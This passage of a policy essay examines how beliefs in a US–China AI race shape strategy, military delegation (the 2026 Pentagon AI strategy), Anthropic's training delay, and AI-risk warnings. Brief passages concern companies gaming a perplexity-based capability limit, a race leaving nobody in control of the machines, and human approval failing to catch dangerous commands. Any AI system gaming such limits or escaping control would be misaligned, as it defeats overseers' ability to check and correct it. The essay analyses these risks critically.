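One of his co-authors sets out the evidence in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. China's most comprehensive AI plan is about spreading AI through the economy and mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). The government has not pooled the country's computing power, as a serious state project to build AGI would require. Zhipu, a Chinese developer that does want to build AGI, has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

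Claims of an AI race have also been useful to the people who make them. Transformer recounts that in 2017 Sam Altman sought billions in government money for OpenAI by warning American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded that the warning was just a sales pitch.

None of this rules out a secret Chinese programme, since governments don't publish all their plans. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) says only that China is not obviously racing to superintelligence "at any rate in public". It adds that China may feel compelled to start if the narrative of a race takes hold.

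A little evidence suggests that the story of an AI race is already having an effect in China. In the first line of an AI plan published in the summer of 2025, the White House declared that the United States was in a race for global dominance. At a meeting in Shanghai, a Chinese participant said this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures. That is only one person's remark, but it describes how American expectations could make China behave more as Americans expect.

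There is also good evidence that the rivalry is real. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. China's latest five-year plan cautiously mentions exploring ways to develop it, and the government has told the country's AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that a rival with vastly more powerful AI would be a national security emergency, so no superpower will accept falling far behind. On this view, a country would be foolish to wait for proof that its rival had started.

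Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect a crash programme to build superintelligence to lead to extreme escalation, because rivals would try to sabotage it, so they don't recommend that the United States sprint. Two months earlier, Wang, who then ran Scale AI, had told President Trump in a full-page newspaper advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War".

The belief in a race is better founded for weapons than for superintelligence. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that scholars tend to reject the term "arms race" for AI competition as a whole, because AI has so many civilian uses, but agree that this competition could include an arms race in military AI. China may want better drones even if it isn't pursuing superintelligence. American officials who expect Chinese forces to use more AI are probably right, but there is much less evidence that China will reach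 superintelligence first.

### From national stories to policy

Governments can also persuade themselves to rush even if they don't see themselves as racing. Bareis and Katzenbach (2022) compared the AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany. All four governments presented AI as inevitable and disruptive, and therefore as something that required them to lead, according to the summary in *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025). Bareis and Katzenbach argue that this produces a "lock-in", because governments want returns on their investments and must keep their promises. Van Lente found the same with promises about high-definition television.

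In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) trace the pressure to move first back to Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist who argued in a 1993 paper for NASA that superhuman machines would offer such an advantage that people would stop at nothing to build them first. Fisher and Severini conclude that if AGI becomes inevitable, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors believed it was.

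This is plausible, but it also requires people to believe that being first matters. Someone who thinks that AGI is inevitable and that latecomers can copy it cheaply would do better to let others pay for the research. Fisher and Severini also study how people argue about AI, not how companies or governments decide what to build, so their conclusion is only a reasonable hypothesis.

Oldenburg and Papyshev look at how such stories might influence regulation. They compare three texts: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's warning about extinction, the investor Marc Andreessen's manifesto for faster progress, and a statement from a research group concerned with AI's present harms. Each treats the future as more or less fixed unless people adopt its remedy. They find similar assumptions in government policy but acknowledge that they can't tell how the ideas get there, so the similarity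 doesn't show that the texts influenced policy.

It is easier to see how people use the race story in particular disputes. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who argued that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to burden developers with European-style rules. In 2024, a website paid for by Andreessen's firm warned that a Californian bill requiring safety tests for powerful models would "let China take the lead on AI". The governor vetoed the bill, but concern about China may have played no part in his decision. His stated objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, whether or not people used them for anything risky.

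A belief in a race doesn't lead to any one policy either. President Biden's officials thought they were racing China to AGI, and restricted exports of advanced chips while ordering safety measures at home. President Trump revoked Biden's order on AI on his first day in office, and his administration later allowed some advanced chips to go to China. It justified this policy too as the way to win the race.

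### "Speed wins"

American military policy now openly uses the race to justify faster delegation. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued an AI strategy for what the Trump administration calls the Department of War (2026). He writes that military AI will be "a race for the foreseeable future, and therefore speed wins", and concludes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how well an AI system's behaviour matches what its users intend.

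One of the strategy's seven main projects will develop AI agents for managing battles and supporting decisions, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. This wording still allows a person to decide whether to strike. But an officer who must approve targets at machine speed could easily end up like the claims reviewer with hundreds of requests a day.

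The strategy also makes it costly for officers to hold back.

- The department wants the newest AI models in use within 30 days of their public release, which leaves little time to learn how each one fails.
- A "Barrier Removal Board" meets every month and can waive any requirement that is not in a statute.
- Officials will measure how much people use each AI system, and will base future funding mainly on use and on effects on the mission.
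- Military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI and autonomous systems face a review of their funding.

To protect the unit's budget, even an officer who doubts there is a race will have to use AI. If use then rises, officials may take the increase as evidence that troops trust the technology.

The belief in a race probably affects how much checking the department does more than whether it uses AI at all. Hegseth gives other reasons for adopting AI, such as making the forces more lethal and efficient, and these would apply even if no rival had any AI. But they don't explain why moving too slowly would be worse than fielding a system that doesn't do what its users intend. If no rival were catching up, the department could test each model for another six months and lose little.

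Hegseth writes that the United States must build on its existing lead, whereas believers in the missile gap thought the rival was ahead. One could equally argue that a lead gives a country room to be careful. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this point in 2024 when he urged the United States to race so that it could later give up part of its lead for safety. A government that treats any loss of its lead as unacceptable will never make that trade.

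Hegseth has since proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes together. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that officials want it to begin operating by 1 October 2027. The command needs approval from Congress, although the officials in charge wrote that Hegseth could delegate his existing powers if Congress didn't act. When Hegseth announced the plan, he said that cheap drones can defeat much more expensive weapons, a reason that doesn't depend on a race in AI.

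The Maven targeting system is weaker evidence that beliefs about a race speed delegation. Newsweek reported that it helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the war with Iran that began in February 2026. The 2017 memo that created Maven called for AI to keep the country's advantage over increasingly capable adversaries, which explains why the department built the system but not why commanders relied on it in Iran. The public text of Hegseth's strategy also doesn't mention Maven.

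Congress could limit what the department may waive. In July, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported a first step toward this. If Congress writes such rules into law, the Barrier Removal Board will not be able to waive them.

### When people expect autonomy and hold back

Expecting AI to act on its own can also lead people to restrain it. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. On 10 November 2026, in an amended filing for its share offering, the company stated that it had met this threshold. It based the decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models. The policy allows this because the threshold applies whether the company has seen such a speed-up or only expects one.

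Three weeks later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, so the company was apparently acting on what it expected. Anthropic will also experiment with waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable. The wait directly limits delegation, because the company will have a capable model but not yet let it do that research.

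The effect may be very small. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, about a twentieth of the delay. A likely reason is that Anthropic's smaller experiments continue, and much of what it learns in the meantime will go into the delayed model. Other companies also keep working.

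If the length of the tasks that AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by about 30% in six weeks but by less than 2% in three days. A forecast that leads to such a short delay is barely self-defeating. The six weeks could still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses them to fix a security weakness, since the benefit of the fix doesn't depend on the length of the delay.

A company that slows down alone also risks losing business to competitors that don't. On the same day as Amodei's announcement, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, but a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one.

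In the example of the two countries, an agreement like this could work by reducing *p*. A company that is confident its rivals will wait has less reason to hurry, just as an insured depositor has less reason to join a bank run. But to have that confidence, companies would need a way to check on one another.

OpenAI suggested measuring ability by *perplexity*, a score for how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December that this measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. If he is right, companies could formally comply with the limit while their agents became steadily more capable.

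In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill, which has not become law, would ban superintelligent AI and systems with certain traits that might lead to it, and pause the development of advanced AI. One objection is that an American ban would not bind China. Trump, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, insists that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

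Whether this objection succeeds depends on how much the winner would gain. With the figures in the table, a ban in one country would reassure the other, which would then prefer to keep review as well. If being the only country to drop review were worth 12, the other country would respond to the ban by dropping review. Neither government knows which case it is in, and talk of a race encourages both to assume the second.

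### Do warnings advertise what they warn of?

Both the people who want AI companies to slow down and the companies' salespeople often stress how powerful AI will be. In 2021 Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts an industry's boasts and merely adds frightening consequences. A critic who warns that a company's product will soon outthink humanity is repeating the company's best selling point, and may distract people from what the product does badly today.

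Anthropic's November statement shows how a warning can also serve as advertising. The company disclosed a risk to the public, but in a document for investors, some of whom must have been pleased to read that its models may soon speed up its own research. The statement could still be sincere. Companies that sell shares have to disclose serious risks, and delaying the next model's training is expensive, which makes advertising a less likely motive.

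Warnings have also helped start new competitors. Researchers alarmed by OpenAI's rapid progress left to found Anthropic, which now competes with it to build the most capable models. Altman and Elon Musk both endorsed Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which argued that a superintelligent machine could destroy humanity, and both went on to found companies that are trying to build very powerful AI.

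Governments can draw the same lesson from a warning. According to Transformer, the idea spread among American officials after ChatGPT's release that AGI might come soon and suddenly, and that whoever had it first could gain lasting dominance. Some people who worked on the chip restrictions came from research on catastrophic risks. (Transformer's main funder also financed two of the institutions it discusses.) An official who hears that AGI could give its owner control of the world may well conclude that the United States should get it first.

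Vinsel's other worry, that warnings distract from present harms, has some support. O'Sullivan points out that governments have set up task forces on the most advanced AI and drafted rules for hypothetical systems, while laws on labour and surveillance fall behind. But labour laws might have fallen behind even without warnings about superintelligence, and attention to one problem doesn't always reduce attention to another. The EU's AI Act mostly concerns present uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and Britain's AI Security Institute studies both catastrophic risks and more immediate ones.

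Warnings about autonomous AI have also become harder to dismiss as hype. In 2021 it was reasonable to suspect that people who gave them were taking the industry's promises too seriously. Agents can now finish week-long software tasks, so a warning that was hype then may now be a fair description, although it can still attract the wrong audience.

Saying nothing would also have drawbacks. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers without direct experience of superintelligence to dismiss it as science fiction, and they point out that something can be hard to imagine without being improbable. People found viruses hard to imagine before modern medicine. A government that hears no warnings will not train inspectors or write rules in advance. Both take years, so neither would be ready when needed.

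Warnings can at least get attention quickly. In May 2023, hundreds of AI experts signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Fisher and Severini note that less than two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed steps towards global governance of AI and cited the experts' warnings as the reason. The statement evidently influenced what he talked about, but it didn't noticeably slow AI companies, several of whose leaders had signed it.

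What a warning emphasises may matter more than how alarming it is. If people conclude from a warning that the first country to drop review would gain lasting dominance, the payoff in the table for dropping review alone could rise from 8 to 12, and both countries would race. They might instead conclude that a race could leave nobody in control of the machines, harming every country, including the winner. If that belief takes 3 from every outcome in which either country drops review, a country will keep review unless it thinks its rival is more than 5/9 likely to drop it, up from 1/3.

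Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang doubt that fear of losing control would be enough to slow an AI race. During the Cold War, some people thought it better to risk nuclear war than to lose to communism, and officials in an AI race might likewise accept a double-digit chance of losing control rather than fall behind. A more frightening warning would achieve little with them unless they also had reason to think the other side would stop.

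Warnings about particular failures are less likely to backfire. For example, Anthropic reported that its hired testers had caught few dangerous commands. That finding does not suggest that AI will bring anyone world domination. Other companies could learn from it that a person who clicks "approve" is a poor safeguard, which is useful to know no matter how far away superintelligence is.
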